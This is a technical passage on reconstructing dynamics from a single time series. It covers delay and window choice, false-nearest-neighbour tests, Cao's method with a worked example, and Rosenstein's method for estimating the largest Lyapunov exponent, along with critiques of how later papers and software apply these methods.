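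I(τ) = Σ pᵢⱼ ln[pᵢⱼ/(pᵢpⱼ)]

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of readings in bins i and j, and pᵢⱼ is the share of pairs whose first reading is in bin i and second is in bin j. If the two readings in a pair were unrelated, pᵢⱼ would equal pᵢpⱼ and I would be zero.

For the logistic map, cutting the range at 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854 puts a quarter of the long-run values in each of four bins. From any bin, the next value can land in only two of the four, with equal probability. Each possible pair then has pᵢⱼ = 1/8 while pᵢpⱼ = 1/16, so I(1) = ln 2. After two steps, all four bins are equally likely from any starting bin, so I(2) = 0. The first value still completely determines the later one, but four bins are too coarse to show it.

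Fraser and Swinney chose the delay at which mutual information reaches its first minimum, where the later reading adds the most new information. Hegger and colleagues consider a marked minimum a good candidate, but warn that the argument concerns pairs of readings and must be modified when m is more than two. Many records also lack a clear minimum. *Nonlinear Methods for Analyzing Pose in Behavioral Research* (2026) plots mutual information curves for human movement and concludes that a single delay is rarely justified unless the movement is rhythmic. It instead marks a range of plausible delays, and an analyst can repeat the whole calculation across such a range to check whether the result holds. Quarterly or yearly economic series leave little choice of delay, and *Phase spaces of phase spaces* (2026) uses one sampling step.

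### The total window

A delay vector spans a window of (m − 1)τ from its oldest reading to its newest. Three readings four steps apart and five readings two steps apart both span eight steps, and if the signal is smooth, the two extra readings add little. Dimitris Kugiumtzis therefore argued in 1996 that analysts should choose the window before either m or τ, and make it at least as long as the system's average oscillation. If an oscillation lasts about 24 readings, a window of that length gives a delay of six readings when m = 5, which is also where the autocorrelation first reaches zero. When m = 9, the delay is three, and keeping it at six would double the window and let errors grow for twice as long.

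Rosenstein and colleagues also prefer to fix the window, and suggest treating the first minimum of mutual information as a window rather than a delay. But they report that this approach did not consistently find the best window when Martinerie, Albano and colleagues (1992) tested it on three simulated systems, including Lorenz's, in *Mutual Information, Strange Attractors, and the Optimal Estimation of Dimension*.

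Researchers have not settled whether the window matters more than the delay. Small and Tse, in *Optimal embedding parameters*, cite one study of long, clean records that found the delay crucial but not the window, and another of small data sets that found the window crucial. The second study is more relevant to short records.

Small and Tse also give a criterion designed for short, noisy series. It treats the choice as a problem of data compression. To describe a record with a window of d readings, one states the first d values in full and then only the error of each later prediction. Leaving out terms that hardly change, the length of this description for N readings is

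L(d) ≈ (d/2) ln V + ((N − d)/2) ln E + d

where V is the variance of the starting values and E is the mean squared prediction error. The predictor is very simple: find the most similar past vector and use whatever came next. The best window is the d that makes L smallest.

The formula shows why short records need short windows. If a typical prediction error is a tenth of the standard deviation, lengthening the window by one reading adds ½ ln 100 + 1, or about 3.3, to the description length. To offset this, E has to fall by about 6% in a record of 100 readings, but by only 0.3% in a record of 2,000.

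Small and Tse tried this on the Rössler system, a chaotic system of three equations, with 5% noise. As the record grew from 118 readings to 5,000, the best window grew from about 10 readings to 35, or from roughly a third of an oscillation to slightly more than a whole one. With 2,000 readings, the criterion gave a window of 15 readings, while the standard rules gave about 32. Models built with the shorter window had an average one-step error of 0.151 instead of 0.158. For yearly sunspot numbers from 1700 to 2000, the criterion gave a window of 6 years instead of 18, and the error fell from 13.2 to 12.3. These gains are small, and they are in one-step prediction rather than in estimating an exponent.

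The criterion's result can also be a sign that a record is unsuitable for modelling. For a recording of a human heart in ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous irregular rhythm, it gave a window of only two readings. Models built with either window failed to reproduce the rhythm, and Small and Tse concluded that it was best not to build a model from that record.

Some systems have no single good delay because they move on several time scales. In a magnetic recording of a heartbeat, Hegger and colleagues found that a 10-millisecond delay showed the fast contraction clearly, while a 40-millisecond delay showed the slower recovery clearly. Pecora and colleagues therefore allow unequal delays. They add a lagged reading to the vector only if the readings already in it don't determine the new one. To test this, they check whether similar vectors have similar values at the new lag. For a signal with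 two rhythms in the ratio 8:1, four unequally spaced readings were enough, whereas equal spacing required more than eight.

### Preparing the record

Delay embedding treats similar stretches of a record as returns to the same state, so anything that shifts the readings over time hides those returns. If a series drifts upwards by several times its usual variation, a state from the first year never looks close to the same state in the tenth. Subtracting a smooth trend fixes this when the drift comes from the instrument or from a slow outside influence that only adds to the signal. Replacing each reading with its change from the previous one removes drift too, but it doubles the variance of independent measurement noise and shrinks any slowly varying signal.

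Subtraction doesn't help if the system's rule itself changed. A *recurrence plot*, which marks every pair of times at which the delay vectors were close, can reveal such a change. In a steady record, the marks cover the plot evenly. Hegger and colleagues show a plot for a vibrating string in which the beginning of the recording appears as a paler band, because somebody had been adjusting the apparatus. Discarding that part of the recording fixes the problem.

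Subtracting the average for each calendar month removes the seasonal effect if the season only adds a regular cycle to the data. But if the season changes how the system behaves, as winter changes how a plant grows, the same reading in January and July belongs to two different states. The analyst can then compare states only at the same time of year, which leaves one usable moment per cycle.

A simple moving average usually preserves the embedding, and Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli extended their theorem to cover it. A recursive filter, which uses its past output as input, is riskier because that stored output adds an extra variable to the rebuilt state. Any smoothing that uses later readings also gives a forecasting test information from the future, unless the analyst filters the held-back data separately.

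Missing readings should remain as gaps in the series, because closing a gap would make non-consecutive readings adjacent and create states that never occurred. It is safest to drop every vector that needs a missing reading, which removes up to m vectors for each one. Interpolation is reasonable only across gaps much shorter than an oscillation.

The delay cannot be shorter than the sampling interval, so if the signal changes completely between readings, no choice of delay can recover the system's state. Sampling faster than the signal changes adds readings but no extra passes around the attractor, so a thousand readings of ten oscillations still cover only ten passes.

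### The Theiler window

Fast sampling creates another problem, because the point closest to a given state can be the reading just before or after it. Suppose a signal of amplitude 1 completes a cycle every 100 readings, and a delay of a quarter cycle turns each pass into a rough circle. Successive points are then 0.063 apart. If ten passes spread evenly across a band one unit wide, neighbouring passes are 0.1 apart, so a search for the closest point will find one on the same pass.

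Two points one step apart on the same path can't be used to measure how errors grow, because their separation reflects only the zero exponent. Averaging over many such pairs gives an exponent estimate much too close to zero.

The *Theiler window* w prevents this by requiring neighbours to be more than w readings apart in time. Pecora and colleagues credit this kind of exclusion to the physicist James Theiler, who introduced it in 1986. To choose w, Hegger and colleagues recommend a *space-time separation plot*, which shows how far apart pairs of states typically are for each gap in time. The distance grows with the gap at first, because the two states still belong to the same stretch of motion. A suitable w is larger than the gap at which this growth ends, and the length of one average oscillation is a common rough choice.

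In a short record, the exclusion removes a large share of the possible neighbours. With 300 vectors and w = 30, each point in the middle of the record loses 60, a fifth of the total, and those that remain are on average further away.

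## Choosing the embedding dimension: false neighbours and Cao's method

The embedding theorems guarantee a sound reconstruction for any m above twice the attractor's dimension, but an analyst with one measured record doesn't know that dimension. In a short record, choosing a very large m to be safe leaves fewer vectors, moves neighbours further apart and adds noisy readings that contain little information about the present state. Most analysts therefore start at m = 1 and increase it until nearby vectors represent similar states.

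The Hénon map, which the astronomer Michel Hénon introduced in 1976, shows what goes wrong when m is too small. Written for a single variable, its rule is

x' = 1 − 1.4x² + 0.3 × (previous x)

Suppose the present reading is 0.5 at two different moments, but the reading before it was 0.6 in one case and −0.6 in the other. The next readings are then

1 − 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83

1 − 0.35 − 0.18 = 0.47

With m = 1 the two moments look identical, yet their next readings differ by 0.36. With m = 2 the vectors are (0.6, 0.5) and (−0.6, 0.5), which are 1.2 apart and so are not neighbours. At m = 1 the two points are *false nearest neighbours*, meaning they look close only because the vector contains too few lagged values. Two readings of this map determine the next one, so one extra lagged value is enough.

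### The test of Kennel, Brown and Abarbanel

In 1992 Matthew Kennel, Reggie Brown and Henry Abarbanel turned this idea into a test. They numbered each delay vector by its oldest reading instead of its newest:

yᵢ(m) = (x(i), x(i + τ), …, x(i + (m−1)τ))

The vectors are the same as before, and going from m to m + 1 now adds the next reading, x(i + mτ). For each vector, the analyst finds the nearest other vector, at a distance R, and adds the next reading to both. The neighbour is false if either of these is true:

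- the two added readings differ by more than r times R
- the two lengthened vectors are more than s standard deviations of the series apart

*Reliable Estimation of Minimum Embedding Dimension Through Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbors* (Chelidze, 2017) gives the original thresholds as r = 10 and s = 2. If the present readings in the Hénon example were 0.50 and 0.51 instead of equal, the next readings would be 0.83 and 0.46. The new gap is 37 times the original, so the neighbour is false.

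The analyst repeats the test for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the share of false neighbours falls below a chosen threshold. *Persistent Homology of Time Series through Complex Networks* (2026) gives a threshold of 1–2%, while Garland (2018), in *Prediction in Projection*, used 10% for a laser record.

Analysts used the test for more than thirty years without a proof that it works. *On the convergence of the False Nearest Neighbours algorithm* gives one for very long, noise-free records. If the system is sufficiently chaotic and m is smaller than the attractor's dimension, the share of false neighbours tends to 100%, whatever the thresholds. If m is larger than the dimension of the state space and r is large enough, the share tends to zero. For systems like Lorenz's, whose attractor has no volume, m only has to equal that dimension. The test therefore gives an embedding dimension of at most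 3 for the Lorenz system and at most 2 for the Hénon map.

The embedding theorem of Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli requires m = 5 for the Lorenz system, so a reconstruction with m = 3 may map two different states to the same vector. Newer theory proves that such collisions involve a negligible share of states, and that forecasts from past neighbours still become exact at almost every state as the record grows. The proof does not cover noise or establish how long the record must be.

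### Why the thresholds matter

With a finite record, the test can find a low dimension in data that have none. Take 1,000 independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two such numbers differ by more than z with probability (1 − z)². If a vector's nearest neighbour is at distance R, the ratio test therefore calls it false with probability (1 − rR)², or never if rR is more than 1. In one dimension, neighbours are extremely close, so nearly all of them are false. With more dimensions, the same 1,000 vectors are more thinly spread and R grows. Ignoring the edges of the range, r = 10 gives these shares:

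| m | False neighbours among 1,000 random numbers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 4 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

A 10% cutoff would give m = 4 and a 1% cutoff would give m = 5, so either would lead an analyst to describe random numbers as a low-dimensional system. More data only raises the m at which this happens. Chelidze reports that keeping the share of false neighbours above zero requires at least about r^m readings, or 100,000 for r = 10 and m = 5.

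Kennel, Brown and Abarbanel added a size test, with threshold s, to deal with this. In high dimensions, a random vector's nearest neighbour is so far away that the pair fails the test, and the share of false neighbours rises again. But Chelidze found that the share still dips at low dimensions first, much like it does for a low-dimensional system with some noise. The size test can also classify pairs as false neighbours at large m when a deterministic record is too short.

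A smaller threshold r raises the share of neighbours classed as false in random numbers, but it also misclassifies some true neighbours, because chaos makes them diverge. In the logistic map, all close pairs are true neighbours, and small differences double at each step on average. With a delay of four steps, the added readings therefore differ by about 16 times the original distance, so r = 10 would class most of these true neighbours as false.

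### Cao's method

A good threshold for the ratio depends on the point, the dimension and the series. According to *TRENTOOL*, the guide to a Matlab toolbox for time series, this is why Liangyue Cao's *Practical method for determining the minimum embedding dimension* (1997) proposed replacing the count of false neighbours with an average. Sattin and Martines set out the full calculation in *Search for low-dimensional chaos in a reversed field pinch plasma*.

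For each vector yᵢ(m), find its nearest neighbour and let n be that neighbour's number. The distance between two vectors here is the *maximum norm*, the largest difference between corresponding readings. The vectors (4, 9, 5) and (7, 8, 3) are 3 apart, because their readings differ by 3, 1 and 2. Add the next reading to both vectors and divide the new distance by the old one:

a(i, m) = ‖yᵢ(m+1) − yₙ(m+1)‖ / ‖yᵢ(m) − yₙ(m)‖

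Under the maximum norm, adding a reading to each vector cannot reduce the distance between them, so the ratio a(i, m) is at least 1. It equals 1 when the added readings are no further apart than the vectors already were, and it is large for a false neighbour. If two vectors are identical, the ratio is undefined and the analyst has to leave that pair out.

Next, average over all N − mτ vectors that have a next reading:

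E(m) = mean of a(i, m)

and compare each dimension with the one above it:

E1(m) = E(m+1) / E(m)

When m is too small, each extra reading removes false neighbours, so E falls steeply and E1 is well below 1. When m is large enough, close vectors have close next readings, so the ratio a(i, m) changes little from one dimension to the next and E1 levels off near 1. If E1 stops changing once m is greater than some value m₀, Cao takes m₀ + 1, the first dimension on the plateau, as the embedding dimension.

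Cao added a second quantity because E1 for random numbers also climbs towards 1, only more slowly. It uses just the gap between the added readings:

E*(m) = mean of |x(i + mτ) − x(n + mτ)|

E2(m) = E*(m+1) / E*(m)

In independent noise, the added reading is unrelated to the readings that made the two vectors neighbours. The gap between the two added readings is then that of any two readings chosen at random, which averages 1.13 standard deviations for normally distributed noise, whatever the value of m. E*(m) is therefore constant and E2 stays at 1, apart from sampling error. In a deterministic series, more closely matched histories have more closely matched next readings, so E* falls as m grows towards a sufficient value, and E2 must differ from 1 for at least one m. Noise whose successive values are correlated can also move E2 away from 1, so a departure from 1 does not prove determinism.

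### A worked example

The following eleven readings rise and fall every four steps, and each cycle is 3 units higher than the last:

0, 10, 20, 11, 3, 13, 23, 14, 6, 16, 26

With τ = 1 and m = 1, the first ten readings have a next reading. The nearest value to 10 is 11, at a distance of 1. But 10 is on the way up and 11 is on the way down, so the next readings are 20 and 3. They differ by 17, and the ratio is 17. The nearest value to 0 is 3, and their next readings, 10 and 13, are also 3 apart, so the ratio is 1. All ten ratios are

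1, 17, 1, 17, 1, 17, 1, 17, 1, 10

which gives E(1) = 83/10 = 8.3. The ten gaps between next readings add up to 103, so E*(1) = 10.3.

With m = 2, the nearest neighbour of (10, 20) is (13, 23), the same point in the next cycle, at a distance of 3, and (11, 3) is no longer close. The added readings, 11 and 14, are also 3 apart. The same is true of all nine vectors, and of all eight vectors when m = 3.

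| m | E(m) | E1(m) | E*(m) | E2(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 0.12 | 10.3 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | | 3 | |

E1 reaches its plateau at m = 2, so m₀ is 1 and the embedding dimension is 2. E2 is far from 1 at m = 1, as expected for a deterministic series. Calculating E1(2) required E(3), so a search up to a given m needs vectors with m + 1 readings.

In practice, the curves are less tidy. Sattin and Martines calculated E1 and E2 for the Mackey–Glass equation, a model in which the rate of change depends on the value some time earlier. With the delay they used, the attractor has a dimension of about 3.6. Both curves levelled off at m ≈ 6, below the 8 that the embedding theorem would require. For random numbers, E2 stayed very close to 1 throughout, and E1 slowly approached 1.

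### Errors in later descriptions

Several later papers describe Cao's method incorrectly, and some of the errors change the result. *Deterministic Aspect of the γ-ray Variability in Blazars* (2020) inverts the ratio, defining E1 as E(m)/E(m+1). The curve then approaches 1 from above and levels off at the same m, so someone reading it by eye would still choose the same dimension. But in the worked example the inverted E1(1) is 8.3 instead of 0.12, so a program that looks for the first value above 0.95 would stop at m = 1.

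In the same paper, E1 levels off when m *reaches* m₀, but the chosen dimension is m₀ + 1, which is one too many if read literally. *Nonlinear methods to quantify Movement Variability in Human-Humanoid Interaction Activities* (2018) quotes Cao's condition as m > m₀, which makes m₀ the last dimension before the plateau. Other authors use m₀ for the chosen dimension itself. It is clearer to report the first dimension on the plateau and show the curve.

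Garcia, Perea Durán and colleagues (2026), in *From the Stochastic Embedding Sufficiency Theorem to a Superspace Diffusion Framework*, reverse the meaning of E2 by treating a value near 1 as a sign of determinism and a departure from 1 as a sign of randomness. This rule would classify independent noise as deterministic.

### Cao's five claims

Cao claimed that the method has no subjective parameters apart from the delay, depends little on the length of the record, clearly separates deterministic from random signals, works for high-dimensional attractors, and is quick to compute (quoted in Matsinos, 2018, *Analysis of luminosity measurements of the pre-white dwarf PG 1159-035*).

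The claim about subjective parameters is true of the formulas, which contain no r or s. But the delay is still a subjective choice, and it matters a lot. If the delay is too short, the added reading is almost the same as the last one and barely separates false neighbours, so a small m looks sufficient.

The analyst also has to judge where E1 levels off. *The Optimized Multi-Scale Permutation Entropy and Its Application in Compound Fault Diagnosis* points out that Cao gave no rule for this, and according to Garland, Cao conceded that a slow rise is hard to tell from a plateau. For 1,000 uniformly distributed random numbers, E1 is roughly 0.24 at m = 2, 0.7 at m = 4, 0.85 at m = 6 and 0.9 at m = 8, and it exceeds 0.95 at around m = 10. The last part of that curve could easily be mistaken for a plateau. In the human–humanoid study, E1 gave a dimension of 13 for a noise series, and only E2, which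 stayed near 1, showed that this dimension was meaningless.

The formulas contain no Theiler window, so the analyst must also choose whether to exclude neighbours that are close in time. In a study of a pulsating star's brightness, Matsinos required neighbours to be at least 14 readings apart, the same as the delay. A minimum of 150 gave similar results, and E1 levelled off at about m = 10 in both cases. Chelidze found larger effects in simulated data. Without a time exclusion, noisy oscillations looked much more deterministic than they were.

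Cao's claim about record length is reasonable for clean, low-dimensional data. If m is large enough, the next reading depends smoothly on the vector, so a longer record brings both neighbours and their next readings closer together, and the ratio hardly changes. This holds only if the neighbours are already close. The typical distance to the nearest of N vectors on an attractor of dimension D, as a share of the attractor's size, is of the order of N^(−1/D). With 300 vectors, that is about 6% for the Lorenz attractor and 39% for an attractor of dimension 6. At 39%, a vector's nearest neighbour is hardly a similar state, so comparing their next readings reveals little about the system's rule.

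This also limits the claim about high-dimensional attractors. Sattin and Martines had up to about 10,000 readings of magnetic, electrical and density fluctuations at the edge of a fusion plasma, and the curves looked like those of random numbers. They estimated that their methods could detect dimensions up to about 10, so they concluded only that the plasma's dimension was above 10 and did not try to decide whether its motion was random. With a few hundred readings, the highest detectable dimension is much lower.

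E2 does separate independent noise from a deterministic series, as Cao claimed, though the analyst must decide how far from 1 it must be to indicate determinism. The method is also fast. Comparing every pair among 1,000 vectors takes about 500,000 distance calculations per dimension, which a laptop does almost instantly.

### What noise does

Measurement noise affects the added reading as well as the vector. Without noise, the gap between the added readings of two true neighbours shrinks as the neighbours get closer, but with noise it stops shrinking at about the size of the noise. The ratio of this gap to the distance between the neighbours then grows as that distance falls, even if m is large enough.

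A longer record can therefore make the result worse. In 1997, Carl Rhodes and Manfred Morari showed that even a little noise led the false-neighbour test to the wrong dimension in large data sets, and that the problem worsened as the series grew. Suppose that at m = 2 the neighbours are closer together than the noise level, and the added readings of a typical pair differ by three times the distance between the vectors. That ratio is below the threshold of r = 10. With a hundred times more data, neighbours in two dimensions are about ten times closer, but the noise in the added reading is unchanged. The ratio rises to about 30, so the test classifies the neighbours as false and the analyst adds dimensions that the system doesn't need.

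In a short record, by contrast, the neighbours are so far apart that noise barely changes the ratio, but for the same reason the test can mistake random numbers for low-dimensional data. Collecting more data makes this mistake less likely but makes the test more sensitive to noise, so an analyst with a long, noisy record should raise r or reduce the noise before trusting the result.

Ramdani and colleagues studied the effect of noise on Cao's method. They explained theoretically how it behaves on pure Gaussian noise, then added increasing amounts of noise to series from well-known chaotic models and to real measurements. The method still recognised the noisy series as deterministic, but the choice of embedding dimension was more sensitive to noise. They concluded that the noise must stay below a critical level for the results to be usable. Sensitivity to noise generally decreased as the dimension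 of the underlying system increased, probably because neighbours are further apart in a high-dimensional system, so the same noise is smaller relative to the distances between them.

These findings mean that E2 may still correctly indicate determinism in a noisy record when noise has shifted the plateau in E1 to the wrong m. A clear departure of E2 from 1 therefore does not guarantee that the chosen m is correct.

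### Alternatives to Cao's method

Chelidze compared several versions of the false-neighbour test on simulated series of 60,000 readings. Rainer Hegger and Holger Kantz had proposed discarding pairs too far apart to count as neighbours. This removes misleading pairs, but at large m almost no pairs were left in the random series. In 2002, Kennel and Abarbanel had proposed ignoring the ratio and checking only whether the added readings differ by more than a set share of the standard deviation, after excluding neighbours close in time. That worked on clean data, but with more noise it no longer showed the right dimension.

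In Chelidze's own version, a neighbour is false if it fails either the ratio test or this gap test. Two noisy vectors can be close by accident, so the method also takes the ten nearest candidates for each vector and compares the stretch of record just before and after each candidate with the stretch around the vector. It uses the candidate whose whole stretch stays closest as the neighbour.

Chelidze tested this on the Lorenz system, for which the expected dimension is 3, and on a driven Duffing oscillator, for which it is 4. The standard deviation of the added noise was between 5% and 40% of the signal's. At low noise levels, the share of false neighbours had a clear bend at the right dimension. At high levels, the estimate was still good for the Duffing oscillator and only one too high for the Lorenz system. For random numbers, the share of false neighbours never fell below half.

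These results are better than those of the older tests at the same noise levels, but they come from 60,000 readings, a hundred times more than many real records contain. The method also adds choices, since the analyst must set both thresholds, the number of candidates and the length of the stretches. Chelidze left the effects of the last two for later work.

Cellucci, Albano and Rapp (2003), in *Comparative Study of Embedding Methods*, identify a more basic problem with comparing methods on real data. Any measure used to decide which of two embeddings is better is itself a criterion for choosing an embedding, so the comparison is circular. They conclude that the series alone cannot determine the best embedding. They therefore used three systems with known equations: the Rössler system and two versions of the Mackey–Glass equation. They calculated the largest Lyapunov exponent from the equations,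 then estimated it from 10,000 readings using the embeddings that five criteria recommended. A version of the false-neighbour test gave the best dimension, and mutual information gave the best delay.

That comparison is especially relevant here because it evaluates embeddings by the Lyapunov exponents they produce. Cellucci and colleagues warn that the best embedding for one purpose may not be the best for another. Garland, for instance, found that short-term forecasts often need fewer dimensions than a full reconstruction does.

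### Leaving the choice to software

Many analysts never examine the curves, because a program returns the dimension. *Estimate the embedding dimension* documents a widely available function by Constantino Garcia for the R programming language. The function calculates E1 and E2 and returns the first m at which E1 is at least 0.95 and changes by less than a set percentage at the next m. If no dimension up to the limit qualifies, it returns "NA" (not available).

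The function's default settings reintroduce the thresholds that Cao's method was supposed to avoid. The help text gives the limit on the change as 1%, but the code uses 10%, so two people can believe they applied different rules when they ran the same one. The default delay is one reading, which is too short for most densely sampled signals, and the neighbour search has no Theiler window. The function also adds a tiny amount of random noise by default to prevent identical vectors, but it scales the noise to the smallest gap between any two readings. If two readings are equal, it adds no noise and instead leaves pairs of identical vectors out of E(m).

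The function plots E2 but doesn't use it to choose the dimension. By the estimate above, a series of 1,000 random numbers would pass both conditions at around m = 10, below the default search limit of 15. The function would then return a dimension for a series that has none, with no warning unless the user looks at the plot.

*The Optimized Multi-Scale Permutation Entropy* automates the choice differently, by measuring how much E1 rises at each step and stopping when the latest rise is no more than a fixed fraction of the one before. This rule doesn't require E1 to be close to 1, which noise can prevent, but the user must also choose the fraction.

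With a short record, it is safer to treat the program's answer as the centre of a range. The analyst can plot E1 and E2 for several plausible delays, with a Theiler window, and discard any dimension that appears for only one delay. If the plateau seems to begin at m = 4, the analyst can then estimate the exponent with m = 4, 5 and 6. If the estimate changes greatly across these values, it depends on the choice of m as much as on the system. If E1 is still rising at the largest dimension the record can support, the analyst should report that the record doesn't determine m, and give no horizon based on it.

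## Estimating the largest Lyapunov exponent: Rosenstein's method

Choosing a delay and an embedding dimension turns the record into a list of delay vectors. The rate at which close pairs of vectors separate gives an estimate of λ.

A single pair can be misleading. In the run of the logistic map from 0.300, the value at step 6 is 0.3208, close to the starting value. The trajectories from these two values are 0.0208 apart at first, 0.0900 after two steps, 0.0053 after three and 0.0209 after four. An analyst with only this pair would conclude that errors do not grow, although steady doubling would have made the gap 16 times larger after four steps. The gap shrinks at the third step because the two values then lie on either side of ½, and the map folds them almost onto each other.

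In 1993, Michael Rosenstein, James Collins and Carlo De Luca published *A practical method for calculating Lyapunov exponents from small data sets*, which describes their method of averaging over nearly every pair in a record. PhysioNet, an archive of medical data and software, republished the paper in 2001 together with Rosenstein's program.

### The algorithm

1. Build the delay vectors yᵢ from the record.
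2. For each yᵢ, find the nearest other vector yₙ, measured in a straight line, among those more than one mean period away in time. The mean period is the average length of an oscillation, and it serves as the Theiler window.
3. Follow both vectors forward and record their distance after k steps, dᵢ(k) = ‖yᵢ₊ₖ − yₙ₊ₖ‖.
4. For each k, average the logarithm of this distance over all pairs: S(k) = mean of ln dᵢ(k).
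5. Plot S(k) against k and fit a line to the straight part. The slope divided by the sampling interval is the estimate of λ.

The logarithm makes it unnecessary to correct for the different starting distances. If a pair starts a distance Cᵢ apart and separates at the rate λ, then with a sampling interval Δt

ln dᵢ(k) = ln Cᵢ + λkΔt

and averaging over all pairs gives

S(k) = (mean of ln Cᵢ) + λkΔt

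Because the method averages the logarithms of the distances, the starting distances only move the line up or down. Averaging the distances themselves would let the widest pairs dominate. If one pair goes from 0.001 to 0.003 and another from 0.1 to 0.15, the average distance grows by a factor of 1.5, the same as the wide pair. The average logarithm weights both pairs equally and increases by ln 2.1, which corresponds to a growth factor of 2.1.

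This works only if the same pairs contribute at every k. Pairs near the end of the record run out of readings as k increases, and if the remaining pairs happen to be farther apart, S rises for a reason unrelated to chaos. The analyst can prevent this by using only vectors with enough later readings to reach the largest k. The analyst must also leave out pairs of identical vectors, which are common in coarsely rounded data, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

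Units cause some avoidable mistakes. Rosenstein's program, L1D2, gives time in readings, so a slope of 0.015 per reading from data taken 100 times a second means λ = 1.5 per second. Some authors use binary logarithms and report bits per second, which the reader has to multiply by 0.693 before using the horizon formula.

### Why the curve jumps, rises and flattens

For a chaotic record, S(k) typically jumps during the first few steps, then rises in a roughly straight line, and finally levels off. Only the slope of the straight part estimates λ.

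Hegger and colleagues attribute the jump partly to the separations turning towards the locally most unstable direction and partly to "non-normality", meaning that the directions in which separations grow and shrink are not at right angles. Suppose a separation consists of a growing part of size 1.0 and a shrinking part of size 0.9 that points almost exactly the opposite way. The total separation is about 0.1. By the time the shrinking part has halved, the total is more than 0.5, although the growing part may hardly have changed. A nearest-neighbour search favours these near-cancellations because it selects the smallest distance.

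Delay embedding prolongs the jump because the nearest-neighbour search matches all m readings in each pair of vectors, and some of those matched readings stay in the vectors until the pair has moved forward by a full embedding window, (m − 1)τ.

After this, most of the separation lies along the fastest-growing direction, and S rises at the rate λ. The line may have regular waves, which Hegger and colleagues attribute to the system moving faster in some parts of the attractor than in others. They accept the average slope through the waves as the estimate if that average rises in a straight line.

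The curve levels off when the errors saturate, but it starts to bend earlier. Lorenz's tent rule, which stretches the range and folds it at ½, allows an exact calculation. Two values a distance δ apart on the same side of ½ end up 2δ apart. With probability δ/(1 − δ) they lie on opposite sides, and the fold then lowers the logarithm of their new distance by 1 on average. The expected rise of S in one step is therefore

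ln 2 − δ/(1 − δ)

| Distance δ, as a share of the range | Expected slope | Error in λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.683 | −1.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.641 | −7.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.582 | −16% |
| 0.20 | 0.443 | −36% |

In a record of 500 values from this rule, nearest neighbours start about 0.001 apart and are 0.032 apart after five steps. After that, the slope is more than 5% too low, although the curve still appears to rise steadily.

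### The Lorenz system

Rosenstein and colleagues tested the method on the Lorenz system with σ = 16, r = 45.92 and b = 4, for which the true exponent is 1.50 per second if one time unit is a second. They used three series of 5,000 readings taken every 0.01 seconds, so each covered 50 seconds, or about 100 swings of the system.

They plotted the slope of S(k) against time instead of S(k) itself, so that a straight rise appears as a plateau. The slope stayed roughly constant between 0.6 and 1.6 seconds, which gave an estimate of 1.57 ± 0.03. This is 4.7% above the true value and makes every calculated horizon 4.5% too short. The actual error of 0.07 is more than twice the stated uncertainty, which covers scatter but not the method's bias.

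The usable part of the curve lasts only one second, because the jump takes up the first 0.6 seconds and the attractor's size limits growth after 1.6 seconds. At a rate of 1.57 per second, separations grow only 4.8-fold in that time. Even with 5,000 noise-free readings, the usable part covers just 1.5 Lyapunov times.

### What happens when m or the delay is wrong

Rosenstein and colleagues repeated the calculation for several embedding dimensions on four systems with known exponents. The table gives the error of each estimate.

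| System | Readings | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 7 | m = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic map | 500 | −2.6% | −1.7% | −1.9% | −6.1% | | |
| Hénon map | 500 | −53% | −2.2% | −2.9% | −6.2% | | |
| Lorenz | 5,000 | no estimate | | +2.1% | −0.1% | +4.1% | +4.0% |
| Rössler | 2,000 | no estimate | | −2.3% | −4.0% | −5.2% | −7.2% |

One reading determines the next value of the logistic map, so an embedding dimension of m = 1 is enough. The Hénon map needs two readings, and with only one the estimate is less than half the true value. False neighbours cause this error because they separate to nearly the maximum distance in a single step, which adds to the jump at the start of the curve and flattens the rest. For the Lorenz and Rössler systems with m = 1, Rosenstein and colleagues could not extract an exponent.

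An m that is too large causes much less error. For the Rössler system, the estimate falls slowly as m increases, but even at m = 9 the error is only 7%. An analyst who is unsure which of two dimensions to use should therefore prefer the larger one, if the record still yields enough vectors.

The delay matters more. The errors below are for m = 2 in the two maps and m = 3 in the other systems. Rosenstein and colleagues use the delay at which the autocorrelation falls to 63% of its initial value, marked below in bold.

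| System | Delays tested (readings) | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic map | **1**, 2, 3, 4, 5 | **−1.7%**, −2.2%, −3.0%, −19%, −10% |
| Hénon map | **1**, 2, 3, 4, 5 | **−2.2%**, −2.9%, −6.5%, −19%, −21% |
| Lorenz | 1, **11**, 21, 31, 41 | +9.3%, **+4.1%**, −4.3%, −5.1%, −12% |
| Rössler | 2, **8**, 14, 20, 26 | −22%, **−3.0%**, −4.0%, −7.0%, −10% |

The 63% rule gave the smallest error for every system, and moderately shorter or longer delays increased the error only slightly. Much longer delays lowered the estimate in all cases, probably because the reconstructed attractor then has too many folds to resolve with a short record.

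The Lorenz system with m = 3 and a delay of 11 appears in both sets of tests, with estimates of 1.531 and 1.561. The 2% difference presumably comes from using a different series or choosing a different straight section. Small differences between neighbouring entries therefore deserve little weight.

Rosenstein and colleagues describe the method in their abstract as "robust" to changes in embedding dimension and delay, and these tests support that as long as m is large enough and the delay is not extreme. But the systems are textbook cases with clear straight sections, and Rosenstein and colleagues knew the true exponents. An analyst with a real record has to choose the straight section without knowing the correct slope.

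### Choosing the straight section

This choice is the main subjective step in the method, and it can change the result more than any other setting. For *Strategies for computation of Lyapunov exponents estimates from discrete data*, Fischer and Náprstek (2019) recorded the position of a heavy iron ball rolling in a spherical bowl that a machine shook back and forth, taking 3,072 readings at 100 per second. When they applied Rosenstein's method to the ball's positions and velocities, the curve had two straight sections. The steep one gave an exponent of 11.8 bits per second and the shallow one 0.89.

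A hundredfold growth in error is 6.6 bits, so the steep section implies a horizon of 0.56 seconds and the shallow one a horizon of 7.5 seconds. Nothing in the curve itself showed which exponent was correct, but Fischer and Náprstek considered the lower one more likely because it agreed better with recordings of other configurations of the ball. The steep section comes first, where a jump would be expected, but an analyst who wanted to find strong chaos could easily have chosen it.

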